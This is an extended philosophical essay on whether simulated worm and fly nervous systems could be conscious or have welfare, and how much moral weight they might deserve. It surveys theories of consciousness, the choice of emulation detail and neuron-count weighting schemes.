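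Programmers can't use the figure as a target either, because Feinberg and Mallatt's formula for consciousness is life plus the special features. They argue that life gives an organism a body and with it an individual point of view. A simulation isn't alive, so it would fail with any number of units. Shiu's fly model would fail even though it has 127,400 units, more than the 100,000 figure. By 2025 Feinberg is more cautious, calling living material "likely to be an essential prerequisite" but admitting he can't rule out sentient artificial systems in future.

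His evidence is that everything we know to be sentient is both alive and neurobiologically complex. But all the examples are animals, so they can't show which of the features animals share are necessary for sentience. Someone who rejects the requirement of life could apply the rest of the list to simulations, but would then have to explain why a number based on living neurons should also apply to simulated units.

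### Accounts that require a kind of organisation

Several researchers have proposed criteria for consciousness that don't set a minimum number of neurons. They disagree about whether the adult fly qualifies, but none of their criteria clearly includes the worm.

In 2016 Klein and Barron started from the idea that the vertebrate midbrain is enough for basic experience, even without a cortex. The midbrain combines information about the surroundings, the position of the body and the animal's needs into one model, which the animal uses to decide what to do next. They argued that the insect brain does the same, largely through the central complex, a region that includes the fly's internal compass. They concluded that insects can have subjective experience and that nematodes cannot.

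Their evidence about nematodes includes how the worms search for food, which Feinberg and Mallatt also cite. They explain that a nematode that loses a scent trail searches without a particular target, whereas an animal with a model of its surroundings could head for a place where it had found food before. The maze-learning worms that Gourgou and colleagues studied make this contrast less clear. The larva is also a difficult case, because its central complex takes its adult form only at metamorphosis.

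A critic could also use the small network argument here. A robot lawnmower tracks its position, avoids obstacles and returns to its charger when the battery runs low, which is a simple version of what the midbrain does. Klein and Barron would have to say how rich the model must be, and the answer might imply a minimum number of neurons. Doerig and colleagues object instead that the proposal doesn't compare conscious with unconscious processing in the same brain, so integrated models might merely accompany consciousness.

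Ginsburg and Jablonka propose instead that an animal is conscious if it is capable of unlimited associative learning, which means attaching good or bad value to an open-ended range of new things. The animal must be able to learn about a combination of features separately from the features themselves, connect events separated by a gap in time, learn when something good has turned bad, and use one learned association to form another. For example, if it learns that a smell predicts a shock and then that a colour predicts the smell, it should avoid the colour even though the colour has never occurred with a shock.

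Ginsburg and Jablonka attribute this ability to most vertebrates, some arthropods and cephalopods. Adult fruit flies are good candidates for having it, because they have passed tests of learning across a gap and of building one association on another. Fruit fly larvae easily learn that a smell predicts sugar, but nobody has shown that they meet all the requirements. Worms seem to have only simpler forms of learning. An animal that lacks the ability might still be conscious, since Ginsburg and Jablonka offer it only as a positive marker.

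An unlimited range of lessons does not necessarily require a huge brain, because a small group of cells can represent a great many patterns. If each pattern activates a different set of five cells out of 100, there are about 75 million possible sets. A young larva has roughly 100 of the mushroom body's main cells on each side of its brain. Far fewer than 75 million patterns would be usable in practice, because similar sets interfere with each other. Still, the number of things an animal must be able to learn about does not by itself require anything close to 100,000 neurons. Chaining lessons together and revising them may need more cells, but Ginsburg and Jablonka give no count.

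Brian Key and Deborah Brown, two of the researchers who analysed the worm's trade-off circuit, have a stricter requirement. They argue that a brain can feel something only if it is aware of its own processing of the stimulus, and that it becomes aware by predicting that processing. A circuit that makes such predictions is called a forward model. It estimates what a signal will be at the next moment, compares the estimate with the signal that arrives and uses the difference to correct itself. Key and Brown think that feeling requires a hierarchy of forward models, in which some predict the activity of others. In a 2021 paper with Oressia Zalucki, they concluded that the fruit fly's brain lacks the necessary connections and that flies therefore can't feel pain.

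That verdict predates the published map of the adult fly brain's complete wiring, so it needs checking against that map. A forward model can also be very small. One unit could hold a signal, a second could predict that the signal will fall to 90% of its last value, and a third could calculate the error. After a signal of 1, the prediction is 0.9, so a new signal of 0.9 gives an error of zero and one of 1.5 gives an error of 0.6. Three more units could predict the first group's errors, forming a two-level hierarchy of six units. Hardly anyone would call this system conscious, so Key and Brown also need to say what else consciousness requires.

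None of these accounts is precise enough to yield a minimum number of neurons. They are still more useful than the figure of 100,000, because an experimenter can look for a central model, a type of learning or a set of connections in an animal, and a programmer can check whether a simulation has copied it. The table shows what each account implies about the living animals. "Inferred" marks a verdict that follows from an account's requirements but that, as far as the sources here show, its proponents have not stated. "Yes" means that the animal has some experience, which need not be good or bad.

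| Account | What it requires | Worm | Fly larva | Adult fly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated information theory | Parts that affect one another in loops | Yes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) |
| Lamme, read literally | Feedback between neurons | Slight (inferred) | Slight (inferred) | Yes (inferred) |
| Michel and Lau | Monitoring of perception that feeds general reasoning | No (inferred) | No (inferred) | Unclear |
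| 100,000 neurons, taken alone | A large brain | No | No | Yes |
| Feinberg and Mallatt, full list | Life and a complex brain with all the special features | No | Unclear: an arthropod, but lacks several features | Yes |
| Klein and Barron | One model of body, surroundings and needs | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Ginsburg and Jablonka | Unlimited associative learning | Not shown | Not shown | Probably |
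| Key and Brown | A hierarchy of circuits that predict the brain's own processing | No | No (inferred) | No |

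## Does a simulation need detailed neurons to have welfare?

Suppose that a living fly can suffer, and that a programmer simulates its nervous system in two ways. One simulation uses leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) units, each with a single voltage. The other includes ion channels and branching cells. Both simulated flies eat, groom and avoid heat much as the living fly does. If the programmer simulates an injury, could either of them feel it?

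Coarse functionalists think that feeling depends on broad functions, such as combining the senses, judging things good or bad, and choosing what to do. On their view, a simulation needs neural detail only if those functions fail without it. Fine-grained functionalists think that a simulation must also reproduce some of what happens inside and between cells, such as processing in dendrites, chemical signalling or precise timing. On substrate views, no simulation feels anything, however detailed, because feeling needs living tissue or some other physical basis that no program supplies.

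### Eleven levels of detail

Participants in a 2007 workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute discussed what it would take to copy a human brain. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) sets out 11 levels of detail for simulating a brain, adapted from a list by one of the participants, John Fiala.

| Level | What a model at this level represents |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Mental representations, brain regions, or average activity |
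| 4 | Individual spikes, as in LIF models |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and the state of neuromodulation |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and gene activity |
| 8–9 | The states and positions of protein complexes |
| 10–11 | Single molecules and quantum effects |

In an informal poll, most participants guessed that a copy would need a level between 4 and 6. Two thought simpler models might be enough, and two thought the first copies might need level 8 or 9. A LIF network, at level 4, is at the bottom of the range most participants favoured.

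The poll is weak evidence about welfare because it was about human brains, and Sandberg and Bostrom set consciousness aside. One participant, Randal Koene, said in MIRI's *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014) that the report concentrated on scanning the brain's structure. He said it didn't cover how to work out what an unknown system does from its inputs and outputs, which he considered fundamental to choosing a level. A LIF network with an added dopamine variable also has no clear place on the list, because it has part of level 5 without the ion channels.

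Sandberg and Bostrom's idea of scale separation is more useful. Someone can predict what a computer will calculate without tracking every electric current in it, because small variations in current don't change the logic. This doesn't work for a turbulent fluid, because small eddies affect large ones. If a brain has a level below which the details don't affect anything larger, a modeller can leave those details out. Otherwise, simplified copies will always go wrong somewhere.

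A brain's own noise gives a rough test of how accurate a copy must be. Suppose the timing of a fly neuron's spikes varies by 2 ms when an experimenter repeats the same stimulus. A model whose spikes are 1 ms off is then within the fly's normal variation. A coarse functionalist can reasonably ignore that error. A fine-grained functionalist might too, unless the model produces the timing by a different process from the fly's.

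### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

*Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995) contains the best-known argument that a machine could feel. In its thought experiment, a surgeon replaces your neurons one at a time with silicon chips, each of which responds to every input exactly as the original neuron did. You behave the same throughout. If the final, all-silicon brain feels nothing, your experience must have disappeared somewhere along the way.

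If the experience vanished all at once, replacing a single neuron would make the difference between a vivid experience and none, and Chalmers points out that the known laws of nature have no such jumps. If it faded instead, someone halfway through the process, whom Chalmers calls Joe, would have only a mild twinge where you would have a throbbing headache. Joe would still complain of a throbbing headache, because his brain works just as yours does. He would be thinking clearly but be wrong about nearly everything he feels. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes the experience wouldn't fade at all.

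John Searle suggested that such a patient might notice the loss but be unable to say so. He might hear his own voice calmly report a red object while he was going blind. Chalmers replies that the patient's brain cannot form this horrified new thought, because every part of it is doing what it did before.

A second version of the argument is about what the experience is like. If the silicon brain saw blue where you see red, the surgeon could fit a small silicon circuit beside one of your own and switch between them. Your experience of an apple would change from red to blue and back, and you wouldn't notice. Chalmers thinks this is even harder to believe.

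Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, replies by supposing that an experience is a pattern of activity spread across a brain, and that it has to be brain activity, much as water has to be H₂O. With half the neurons replaced, there may be no fact about whether the thing in Joe's skull is still a brain. There would then be no fact about whether he is having his old experience. He also wouldn't be having a fainter experience, such as a dim headache, that he could be wrong about. A drawback of this reply is that whether someone is in pain can depend on how we define the word "brain". Mogensen also reports a simpler objection from Ned Block, that if Joe is so badly wrong about his own experience, then something in him *is* malfunctioning, even if his behaviour is normal.

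The argument is much weaker when applied directly to a fly. Fading seems absurd in Joe's case because he has beliefs about his experience, and they would all be false. A fly presumably has no such beliefs, so if a surgeon replaced its neurons and its pain faded while it went on guarding an injured leg, the fly would not be mistaken about anything. The argument therefore has to start with humans. If silicon can support a person's pain, then being made of silicon is no obstacle to pain in general, and it would be odd if flies were an exception.

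The argument also doesn't show that LIF units are good enough. Chalmers's chip has to do everything the neuron did, including releasing and responding to chemicals. He describes a system's organisation by its parts, the states each can be in, and how they affect one another. A LIF unit's state consists of one or two numbers, far fewer than a real neuron's. Replacing a brain's neurons with LIF units would therefore change its organisation and probably its behaviour, and Chalmers says his principle doesn't apply in such cases.

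A coarse functionalist can answer that a copy needs to match the circuits but not each neuron. Chalmers's principle requires only enough detail to determine what the system would do in any situation, and he thinks a level coarser than single neurons might be enough. He also notes that the molecules in a living brain change constantly while the brain keeps working as before. If our experience depended on such details, it might be changing all the time without our noticing.

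### Could the fine detail be part of the feeling?

Unlike molecular turnover, simplifying a neuron changes its function. A fine-grained functionalist can also question the evidence for the coarse view. Most theories of consciousness come from comparing what people see consciously with what they process unconsciously. The same dendrites and chemistry are present in both conditions, so the comparison can't show whether consciousness requires them.

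It is hard to see what experiment would settle the matter. Coarse functionalists agree that a copy of a person needs any detail whose removal would change what the person does or reports. They disagree with their opponents only about the other details, and if one of those were removed, the person couldn't tell us that anything was missing. The problem is worse for a fly, which can't report anything.

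The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2026) suggests that the missing detail could be large-scale rhythms in the brain's electrical activity. These rhythms might be a by-product, or they might help keep activity under control without contributing to thought or feeling. They might also do more than that, which he admits is hard to show. According to the summary of *Studies on animal minds suggest consciousness is not computation*, he argues that consciousness arises from oscillations across the membranes of living cells, and that artificial hardware is unlikely to reproduce them.

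If the rhythms matter because they influence when neurons fire, a programmer can add that influence even to a LIF network. For example, a neuron with a threshold 15 mV above rest never fires if a steady input holds it at 14.5 mV. If the programmer adds a term to the equation so that the average activity of the neuron's neighbours raises the level it is approaching by 1 mV, a neuron with a time constant of 20 ms reaches the threshold after about 14 ms. The added term makes the neuron fire in time with the slow rhythm around it. Sandberg and Bostrom make a similar point about detailed models, arguing that rhythms that emerge from the properties of neurons should also emerge in a correct simulation of those neurons.

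If welfare requires the physical oscillation itself, neither copy has welfare. A computer running the detailed model contains numbers that describe voltages rising and falling across membranes, but the electrical activity of its own circuits looks nothing like that. It then makes little practical difference whether we call the position fine-grained functionalism or a substrate view. On this view, a machine could still have feelings, but someone would have to build its hardware with the right electrical dynamics, because adding code to the simulation wouldn't produce them.

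### Does feeling need a living body?

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that computation is probably not enough for consciousness, which he thinks depends on our nature as living organisms. He doesn't rule out conscious machines, and thinks they become more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things.

This sort of view is most appealing when applied to valence. A living fly has to keep repairing and feeding itself or it will die, so some things are good or bad for it. It would make sense if feelings had begun as a way of registering how that effort was going. Nothing comparable is at stake for a program, because a simulated wound doesn't damage the computer running it.

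A functionalist will reply that simulating some processes is enough to reproduce them. A simulated calculation is a real calculation, although a simulated storm makes nothing wet, and we don't know which of these cases feeling resembles. A programmer could also give the simulated fly a store of energy that runs down, and stop the program permanently when it reaches zero. If this doesn't give the fly the right kind of stake in its survival, those who think welfare requires a living body have to explain what the body adds.

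Block suggests that consciousness may require the biological processes that the brain's computations depend on, which aren't computations themselves. According to the summary of his 2025 paper in SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?*, a computation is defined by the role it plays, and something has to play that role, which is biology in people and would be electronics in a simulation. Block concedes that the underlying processes could be described as computations too, but he thinks that anyone who keeps going down will reach something that isn't one. He may well be right, but it doesn't follow that this bottom layer contributes to feeling, since every calculator has one too and nobody thinks it affects the answer to a sum.

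Saad argues in *In Search of A Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* that many views tie consciousness closely to biology without settling whether an artificial system could have it. For example, even if feelings evolved to keep bodies alive, a machine without a body might still have them, just as an aeroplane flies without having evolved from a reptile. To rule out the simulations, a view would have to claim that consciousness requires biology.

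Eric Schwitzgebel discusses two kinds of biological naturalism in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* and finds neither entirely compelling. According to one, familiar kinds of computer aren't conscious because, without something like a metabolism, they can't achieve some broad ability that consciousness requires, such as a flexible memory. A simulated fly that one day learned, remembered and looked after itself as well as a real one would undermine this version, because there would be no missing ability to point to. Anyone who still denied that the simulated fly felt anything would have to say that biology matters apart from what it enables an animal to do, and no experiment on the fly's behaviour could test that.

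### When the answer depends on the chip

Integrated information theory (IIT) differs because its measure of integration, Φ, applies to the hardware and not the program. Φ is calculated from every state the system could be in and the probability that each leads to each of the others. Because Φ depends on how the physical parts could affect one another, a brain could have a high Φ even while all its neurons were silent.

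Two physical switches could be connected so that each copies the other's last position. If one is on and the other off, they swap at every step. The two are integrated, because cutting either connection would change what the pair can do. When an ordinary computer simulates the switches, the program stores their positions as two numbers in memory, and the processor reads each number and writes it into the other's place. The memory cells affect each other only through the processor's circuits, which would be wired the same way if the computer were running a spreadsheet.

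If IIT is right, simulating a worm on an ordinary processor doesn't produce the worm's consciousness. The processor may have some Φ of its own, but that would come from its circuits, not from the simulated worm. Adding ion channels and dendrites to the model doesn't change this, because the more detailed program runs on the same circuits. A neuromorphic chip, whose hardware imitates neurons, could be different if it had a separate circuit for each neuron and the circuits acted on one another as the neurons do. A network of LIF neurons built this way might be conscious even if a far more detailed model on a supercomputer wasn't. But a neuromorphic chip whose circuits each update many neurons in turn may have the same problem as an ordinary processor.

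In *The Unfolding Argument*, Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) object that no experiment could support this verdict. For any network with loops, one can build a network without loops that turns the same inputs into the same outputs. For example, a unit with a loop might keep half its last value and add each new input. If it starts at zero and receives 1 three times, its values are 1, 1.5 and 1.75. Three units in a row, each adding one of the inputs to half the value of the unit before it, produce the same three values without sending any signal back. Unfolding one second of activity in the fly's 139,000 neurons this way, at 1 ms per step, would take 139 million units.

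According to IIT, the network with loops is conscious and the unfolded one isn't, even though they behave identically. Doerig and colleagues imagine a surgeon replacing the part of someone's brain that handles sound with an unfolded implant. The patient still says that the rain sounds lovely, and answers as before in every experiment. They conclude that if the patient still hears, IIT is false, and if the patient doesn't, IIT is beyond the reach of science, because nothing could ever show that the hearing was gone.

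Conversely, an engineer can add a part with a very high Φ to a network, then add a second part that cancels its effect on the output. By choosing the first part, the engineer could build a machine that reports seeing a cat but, according to IIT, is smelling ham. The same method could presumably produce a simulated fly that struggles to escape from heat but, according to IIT, is feeling something pleasant.

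IIT's defenders could answer that they test the theory on human brains, which all have loops, and extend it to other systems because it explains the human cases best. Scientists do sometimes accept what a theory implies about things they can't test separately. But a functionalist theory could explain the same human cases and imply the opposite about the simulation. Doerig and colleagues suggest that brains may have loops simply because unfolded networks usually need far more neurons, and space in the skull is limited. Their argument doesn't apply to global workspace theory, because a network without loops can still broadcast information to all its parts.

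### Playing back a brain

Functionalists also face a puzzle, because a computation is defined partly by what the system would do in situations that don't occur. In *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022) imagine recording every spike in a woman's brain while she sees a green light and presses a button to report it. Electrodes then force each neuron to repeat its recorded activity, overriding whatever it would have done on its own, so the neurons no longer influence one another. Her finger presses the button again, and they ask whether she sees green.

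If she doesn't see green, then spikes alone don't produce experience, since they are exactly the same as before. If she does, Gidon and colleagues block all her synapses, which doesn't change the spikes because the electrodes already control them. Next they cut out her visual cortex, keep it alive and play the recording into both pieces. Anyone who thinks she still sees green has no obvious reason to deny that her neurons would together see it even if the surgeon kept dividing the brain until they were scattered across the world, each firing on schedule.

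Most functionalists would reject the first step, because they think experience depends on how the neurons affect one another, and the electrodes have stopped that interaction. *Does neural computation feel like something?* (2025), by the same group, raises a difficulty for this answer. The group simulated a network of five neurons with ion channels and two inputs. Green light switched on both inputs, and all five neurons fired. Red or blue light switched on only one input, and only one neuron fired.

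The group recorded the neurons' voltages during green light and played them back through a device that continually checks each neuron and injects current only if its voltage departs from the recording. When they showed the network red light during the playback, the device supplied the missing input and all five neurons fired. When they showed it green light, the neurons matched the recording on their own, so the device injected no current and the neurons caused one another to fire as usual.

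Even so, the network could no longer have responded differently to red. If experience depends on the computation, and the computation includes what the network would have done with other inputs, then switching on the device changes the experience without affecting any neuron. The group think this casts doubt on the idea that computation produces consciousness.

A functionalist could say that only the neurons' actual effects on one another matter, and these are all still there. But this makes it harder to explain why a rock isn't conscious. The rock's atoms pass through a long series of states, and with enough ingenuity someone could match these to the steps of any computation. The usual reason for excluding the rock is that it wouldn't have gone through the right steps if the input had been different.

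The other option is to accept the result. The device is connected to every neuron and limits what the network can do even if it never acts, so the network with the device is a different system from the network without it. It seems strange that a pain happening now could depend on what would have happened otherwise, but the alternatives are the scattered brain and the rock. IIT's defenders also have to accept the result, since the device reduces Φ, but this is easier for them because they already hold that consciousness depends on what a system is rather than what it is doing.

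This means that detail isn't enough to give a simulation welfare. A programmer could record the state of every ion channel in the detailed fly during a simulated injury, then play the recording back through the same variables. The playback would be as detailed as the original at each moment, but nothing in it would respond to anything. On either kind of functionalism, it probably has no more welfare than a film of an injured fly.

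### What if dopamine carries the good and the bad?

The playback also shows how a simulation could have the right spikes but no valence. Suppose neuromodulators such as dopamine and the neuropeptides carry valence, so that a fly feels bad partly because these chemicals have changed the way many of its neurons respond. Nobody has shown this, but it is a reasonable guess, since neuromodulators have the lasting, widespread effects one would expect of a mood.

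The LIF neuron described earlier fires every 28 ms, but only while a neuromodulator doubles the effect of its input. A modeller who has recorded it only in an alarmed fly could leave out the neuromodulator and double the neuron's input weights instead. The copy would also fire every 28 ms, so comparing the recordings would not reveal the difference. But when the danger passes and the neuromodulator fades, the real neuron stops firing while the copy continues. The copy produces the spikes that go with alarm, but it was never in a state of alarm that could end, because the doubling is permanently built into its weights.

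If valence requires neuromodulators, making a simulation's neurons more detailed isn't enough to produce it. The mouse cortex simulated on Fugaku has no neuromodulators, so on this hypothesis it has no valence, however detailed its cells or accurate its spikes. A network of simple leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) neurons that included neuromodulators might be a better candidate for valence. Its programmer would need to model what releases each neuromodulator, which cells respond, how long the effect lasts and how it changes learning.

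Whether that would be enough depends again on what matters about dopamine. If its role in the system is what matters, a number that plays the same role is enough. If how it acts inside a cell matters, the model may need those reactions as well, which puts it at level 6 or 7 in Sandberg and Bostrom's list. If the molecule itself matters, no number is enough. The table leaves out this last possibility and all other substrate views, on which every answer would be no. It assumes that the fly is sentient and that neuromodulators carry valence.

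| Copy of the fly | Coarse functionalism | Fine-grained functionalism |
|---|---|---|
| LIF, no neuromodulators | No welfare | No welfare |
| Detailed neurons, no neuromodulators | No welfare | No welfare |
| LIF with working neuromodulators | Welfare, if the larger functions are right | Probably none, unless the missing details turn out not to matter |
| Detailed neurons with working neuromodulators | Welfare, if the larger functions are right | Welfare, if the model includes the right details |
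| Recording of the detailed copy, played back | No welfare | No welfare |

A copy in either of the first two rows might still be conscious. Its experience could be something like the neutral background buzz that Ginsburg and Jablonka imagine in early animals, with nothing good or bad in it. If a programmer added a variable called "dopamine" to a copy in the first row without getting its effects right, the copy would still belong in that row.

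### Does welfare build up part by part?

Vasco Grilo, who writes about the welfare of very small animals, thinks that a simulated worm's welfare would approach a real worm's as the simulation accurately reproduced more of the real worm's components. He doesn't think that reproducing its behaviour perfectly would be enough, because some underlying mechanisms may matter too. This is a sensible middle position, but it doesn't imply that a half-finished simulation would have about half the worm's welfare.

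Some parts may be useless without others. If feeling bad takes ten systems working together, a simulation with nine of them may feel nothing. Chalmers's objection to sudden jumps doesn't rule this out. Every brain in his series works the same way, so nothing would explain a sudden loss of experience. But adding parts to a simulated worm changes how it works, sometimes abruptly. In Morrison and Young's model, for example, a little extra input can permanently switch a neuron into its high state.

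Adding parts to a simulation could also lower its welfare before raising it. Suppose that an injury lowers a living worm's welfare by 10, and that the worm's own painkilling chemicals soon reduce the loss to 2. If a programmer simulated the damage sensors before the painkillers, the simulated worm would suffer five times as much as a real one until the painkillers were added.

It isn't clear what half a worm's pain would be. It might be a milder pain. Nick Bostrom has suggested that a partly replaced brain could have less of an experience without any change in its quality, just as there is less pain when one person is suffering than when two are. On Mogensen's view, there might be no fact about whether the half-finished worm was in pain.

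Even if welfare appears all at once, our estimate of it can rise smoothly. Grilo is interested in *expected* welfare, which multiplies how much welfare a being would have by the probability that it has any. Suppose that a simulation gains all of the worm's welfare at once when it has enough of ten parts, and that we have no idea how many are enough. With five parts in place, the chance that it has welfare is 50%, and with nine it is 90%. Each part therefore raises the expected welfare by a tenth of the worm's.

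## How much moral weight should a simulated worm or fly get?

How much good it does to spare a simulated fly an hour of suffering, compared with sparing a person an hour of pain, depends on how likely the simulation is to feel anything and how much it can feel if it does. People who have tried to quantify the second factor have considered values from equality with a human down to less than a billionth of that.

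### Probability and welfare range

A being's welfare range is the difference between the best and the worst welfare it can have at a given time, usually stated as a fraction of a human's. Multiplying the range by the probability of sentience gives an expected weight. For a simulation, that probability depends on both the chance that the living animal is sentient and the chance that the copy is sentient if the animal is.

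Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that flies are sentient, and a 10% chance that a particular fly model is sentient if flies are. The model then has a 5% chance of being sentient. If a sentient fly's welfare range is a thousandth of a human's, the model's expected weight is 0.05 × 0.001, or 5 in 100,000. Sparing 20,000 such models an hour of the worst they can feel would do as much expected good as sparing one person an hour of the worst a human can feel.

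Someone might give a fly less weight because its welfare range is small. They might also think its suffering counts for less than equal suffering in a person, a reason the welfare range doesn't cover. Brian Tomasik's website Reducing Suffering describes this distinction, drawn by the philosopher David DeGrazia. On the first view, hitting a raccoon is less bad than hitting a person because the raccoon suffers less, while on the second it would be less bad even if both suffered equally.

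### Raising neuron counts to a power

A simple way to estimate a welfare range is to start from the number of neurons:

welfare range = (neurons in the animal / neurons in a human)^α

The exponent α determines how strongly the range depends on the number of neurons. If α is 1, the range is proportional to that number. If α is 0.5, an animal needs 100 times as many neurons to have ten times the range. If α is 0, every animal with neurons has the same range as a human.

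In *Total number of neurons and welfare of animal populations*, Vasco Grilo tries exponents from 0 to 2 for neuron count, and his best guess is 0.5. He finds that an exponent of 0.188 comes close to the welfare ranges in a book by Bob Fischer, which Rethink Priorities endorses, and explains 78.6% of the variation among them. Tomasik suggests 0.4 because a human has about 100,000 times as many neurons as a cockroach but seems to him to matter at most 100 times as much.

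| Exponent | Worm, 302 neurons | Fly, 139,000 neurons | Worms equal to one fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.188 | 2.6 in 100 | 8.2 in 100 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 4 in 10,000 | 5 in 1,000 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 6 in 100,000 | 1.3 in 1,000 | 21 |
| 1 | 3.5 in a billion | 1.6 in a million | 460 |

The worm's weight varies by a factor of nearly 300 million between the top and bottom rows. By comparison, estimates of 1% and 50% for the worm's chance of sentience differ only by a factor of 50. Grilo's definition of the range already includes the probability of sentience, so multiplying his figures by that probability would count it twice.

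Averaging over exponents doesn't remove the problem, because the result depends on which animal's welfare serves as the unit. Suppose someone thinks exponents of 0 and 1 are equally likely. Measured in human welfare, the worm's average weight is about a half, because an exponent of 1 adds almost nothing. Measured in worm welfare, under the same beliefs, a human is worth either 1 worm or 285 million, which averages to about 142 million, so a worm is worth about 7 billionths of a human. Philosophers call this the two-envelopes problem.

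### Why size might matter

Tomasik imagines a scientist who moves half of someone's brain into another body and rewires both halves so that each can live as a separate person. Most people would probably feel more concern for the two people than for the original one. If so, the whole brain may have already contained something like two people's worth of experience, though the operation could also have created the second person.

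Another argument is that larger brains can make finer distinctions. Shriver's report for Rethink Priorities, *What Neuron Counts Can and Can't Tell Us about Moral Weight*, describes two ways this might affect welfare, both taken from the philosopher Henry Shevlin. If an animal's feelings run from −10 to 10 in steps of 1, extra neurons might let it feel in steps of 0.1 on the same scale, or they might stretch the scale to run from −100 to 100. Only the second would increase the animal's welfare range, and Shriver knows of no particular reason to favor that possibility.

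A large brain might also contain many small systems that each matter. Tomasik illustrates this with made-up figures, treating a human brain as a million insect-sized parts, of which 100,000 are doing badly at any ordinary moment. If a punch in the face raises that to 200,000, a brain a million times the size of an insect's suffers 100,000 times as much from the blow, which corresponds to an exponent of 5/6 of brain size. Over a lifetime, though, the person would contain a million times as much suffering as an insect that felt bad a tenth of the time, which corresponds to an exponent of 1. So the right exponent might depend on whether we are weighing an injury or a whole life. Tomasik doesn't, however, think that a part of a human brain matters as much as an insect.

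The practical case for neuron counts is stronger. Economists who add up a policy's effects on welfare usually give animals a weight of zero. Shriver thinks weighting animals by neuron count would be better, since neuron counts are measurable and would give animals at least some weight.

### Why the count is a poor guide

Shriver imagines a network of eight neurons in which one neuron excites another directly, and then replaces that connection with a chain of five extra neurons, each of which always makes the next one fire. The network now has 62.5% more neurons but turns every input into the same output as before. It's hard to believe that it can suffer 62.5% more. Evolution tends to remove such useless neurons from real brains, but programmers can include them in a simulation.

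Research on human pain doesn't support a simple count either. In 2013 Tor Wager and colleagues trained a program to tell from brain scans, with more than 90% accuracy, whether someone was in acute physical pain. The program relied on decreases in activity in some places as well as increases in others. Chronic pain often goes with a loss of volume in regions associated with pain. Activity in some regions rises as a person's pain gets worse, but Shriver points out that researchers can't use the amount of activity to tell which of two people is suffering more.

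Intelligence isn't a good reason to count neurons either. Most people don't think a child's pain matters less because the child would score lower on an intelligence test. Some capacities that matter to welfare may need a minimum number of neurons, but in those cases Shriver would look for the capacity itself. He recommends using neuron counts as one of several factors in estimating moral weight.

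The effect of a signal also depends on what else is happening in the brain. In an example from Reducing Suffering, a man exercising to music has 50 neurons signalling pain in his knee and 500 signalling pleasure, and he barely notices the pain. A snail has 50 neurons signalling pain from a shock and only 5 signalling pleasure, and the pain overwhelms it and makes it recoil at once. Counting only the pain signals would give the two pains equal weight.

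Judging an outcome only by how close it is to the worst possible for that system leads to absurd results in very simple systems. Many computer chips contain a circuit that guesses which instructions the program will need next. The circuit can only be right or wrong, so each wrong guess is the worst possible outcome for it, yet hardly anyone would compare that to a zebra being torn apart. Tomasik therefore gives some weight to brain size and some to each animal as a single individual. He also thinks there is no correct exponent for converting brain size into moral weight, because how much a small mind matters is a moral choice. Someone who thinks pain has a real intensity would disagree, but would still need a way to measure it.

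### Counting simulated units

For a simulation, the formula has the further problem that the weight depends on how many units the modeller uses per neuron. Suppose a modeller uses 100 LIF units for each of the worm's 302 neurons, or 30,200 in all. Putting that number into the formula raises the worm's weight 100-fold with an exponent of 1, tenfold with an exponent of 0.5 and 2.4-fold with an exponent of 0.188, even though the units still represent the same 302 cells. With 1,000 units per neuron, the worm would have 302,000 units and would outrank a fly simulated with one unit per neuron.

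Counting operations instead of units has the same fault, because an inefficient program needs more operations to get the same result. Counting physical material is no better. Tomasik compares a computer made of Lego with one built from single atoms that runs the same program, and sees no reason to give the Lego computer more moral weight.

Nick Bostrom argues that the amount of experience depends on how many copies of a mind are running separately, not on how thick their wires are. In his thought experiment, someone slides an insulator lengthwise through every wire of a computer that runs a mind, leaving two thinner computers side by side that do exactly the same thing. If the insulator creates no new experience, each half must contain half of the original experience, and thicker wires would mean more of it. Bostrom thinks the insulator does create a second mind, because afterwards either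 half could behave differently from the other.

In principle, one could count the units in the smallest network that would do the same job, but nobody knows how to find that network even for a single rat neuron. For a copy of an animal, the best available choice is the animal's own neuron count. This should be treated as an upper limit, because a crude model may leave out much of what those neurons do. A network invented from scratch has no corresponding animal whose neurons could be counted.

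The speed of a simulation also matters. On the Loihi 2 chip, Rosen and colleagues' worm network ran about 11.5 times as fast as a living worm. If such a model could feel pain, and if the duration of that pain depended on simulated time rather than real time, an hour of pain on the chip would last more than 11 hours for the model.

Finally, someone might give a simulated brain less weight than a living one with the same number of neurons. Tomasik is largely sympathetic to functionalism but notes that a living cell moves ions, burns fuel and expresses its genes. A simulation that stops at the level of neurons does none of this, so it is a simpler system even by a functionalist's standards. He thinks both brains plausibly deserve significant weight, though not necessarily the same amount.

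### Digital minds compared with soil animals

Grilo has also compared what a dollar could do for digital minds and for the tiny animals in soil. He expresses both in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health for one person.

1. He assumes that a human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, or about 3.2 × 10²² a year, and that a computer produces as much welfare per operation as a healthy human brain.
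2. The best hardware available on 9 November 2023 performed 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar. A dollar therefore buys 0.000133 QALYs, which works out at about $7,500 for the equivalent of one healthy human year.
3. On the other side, he considers a fund that saves human lives. More people eat more food, which takes more farmland, and he assumes that farmland contains fewer soil animals. He estimates that each dollar prevents 5.07 billion years of soil-animal life, most of it lived by nematodes.
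4. He guesses that these lives are bad on balance, with a welfare of −25% of a fully happy animal's. With an exponent of 0.5, preventing them is worth about 70,000 QALYs per dollar.

The soil animals come out about 530 million times ahead. If the exponents are so high that these animals' welfare is negligible, the fund still does about 1,100 times as much good per dollar as the computer because it saves human lives.

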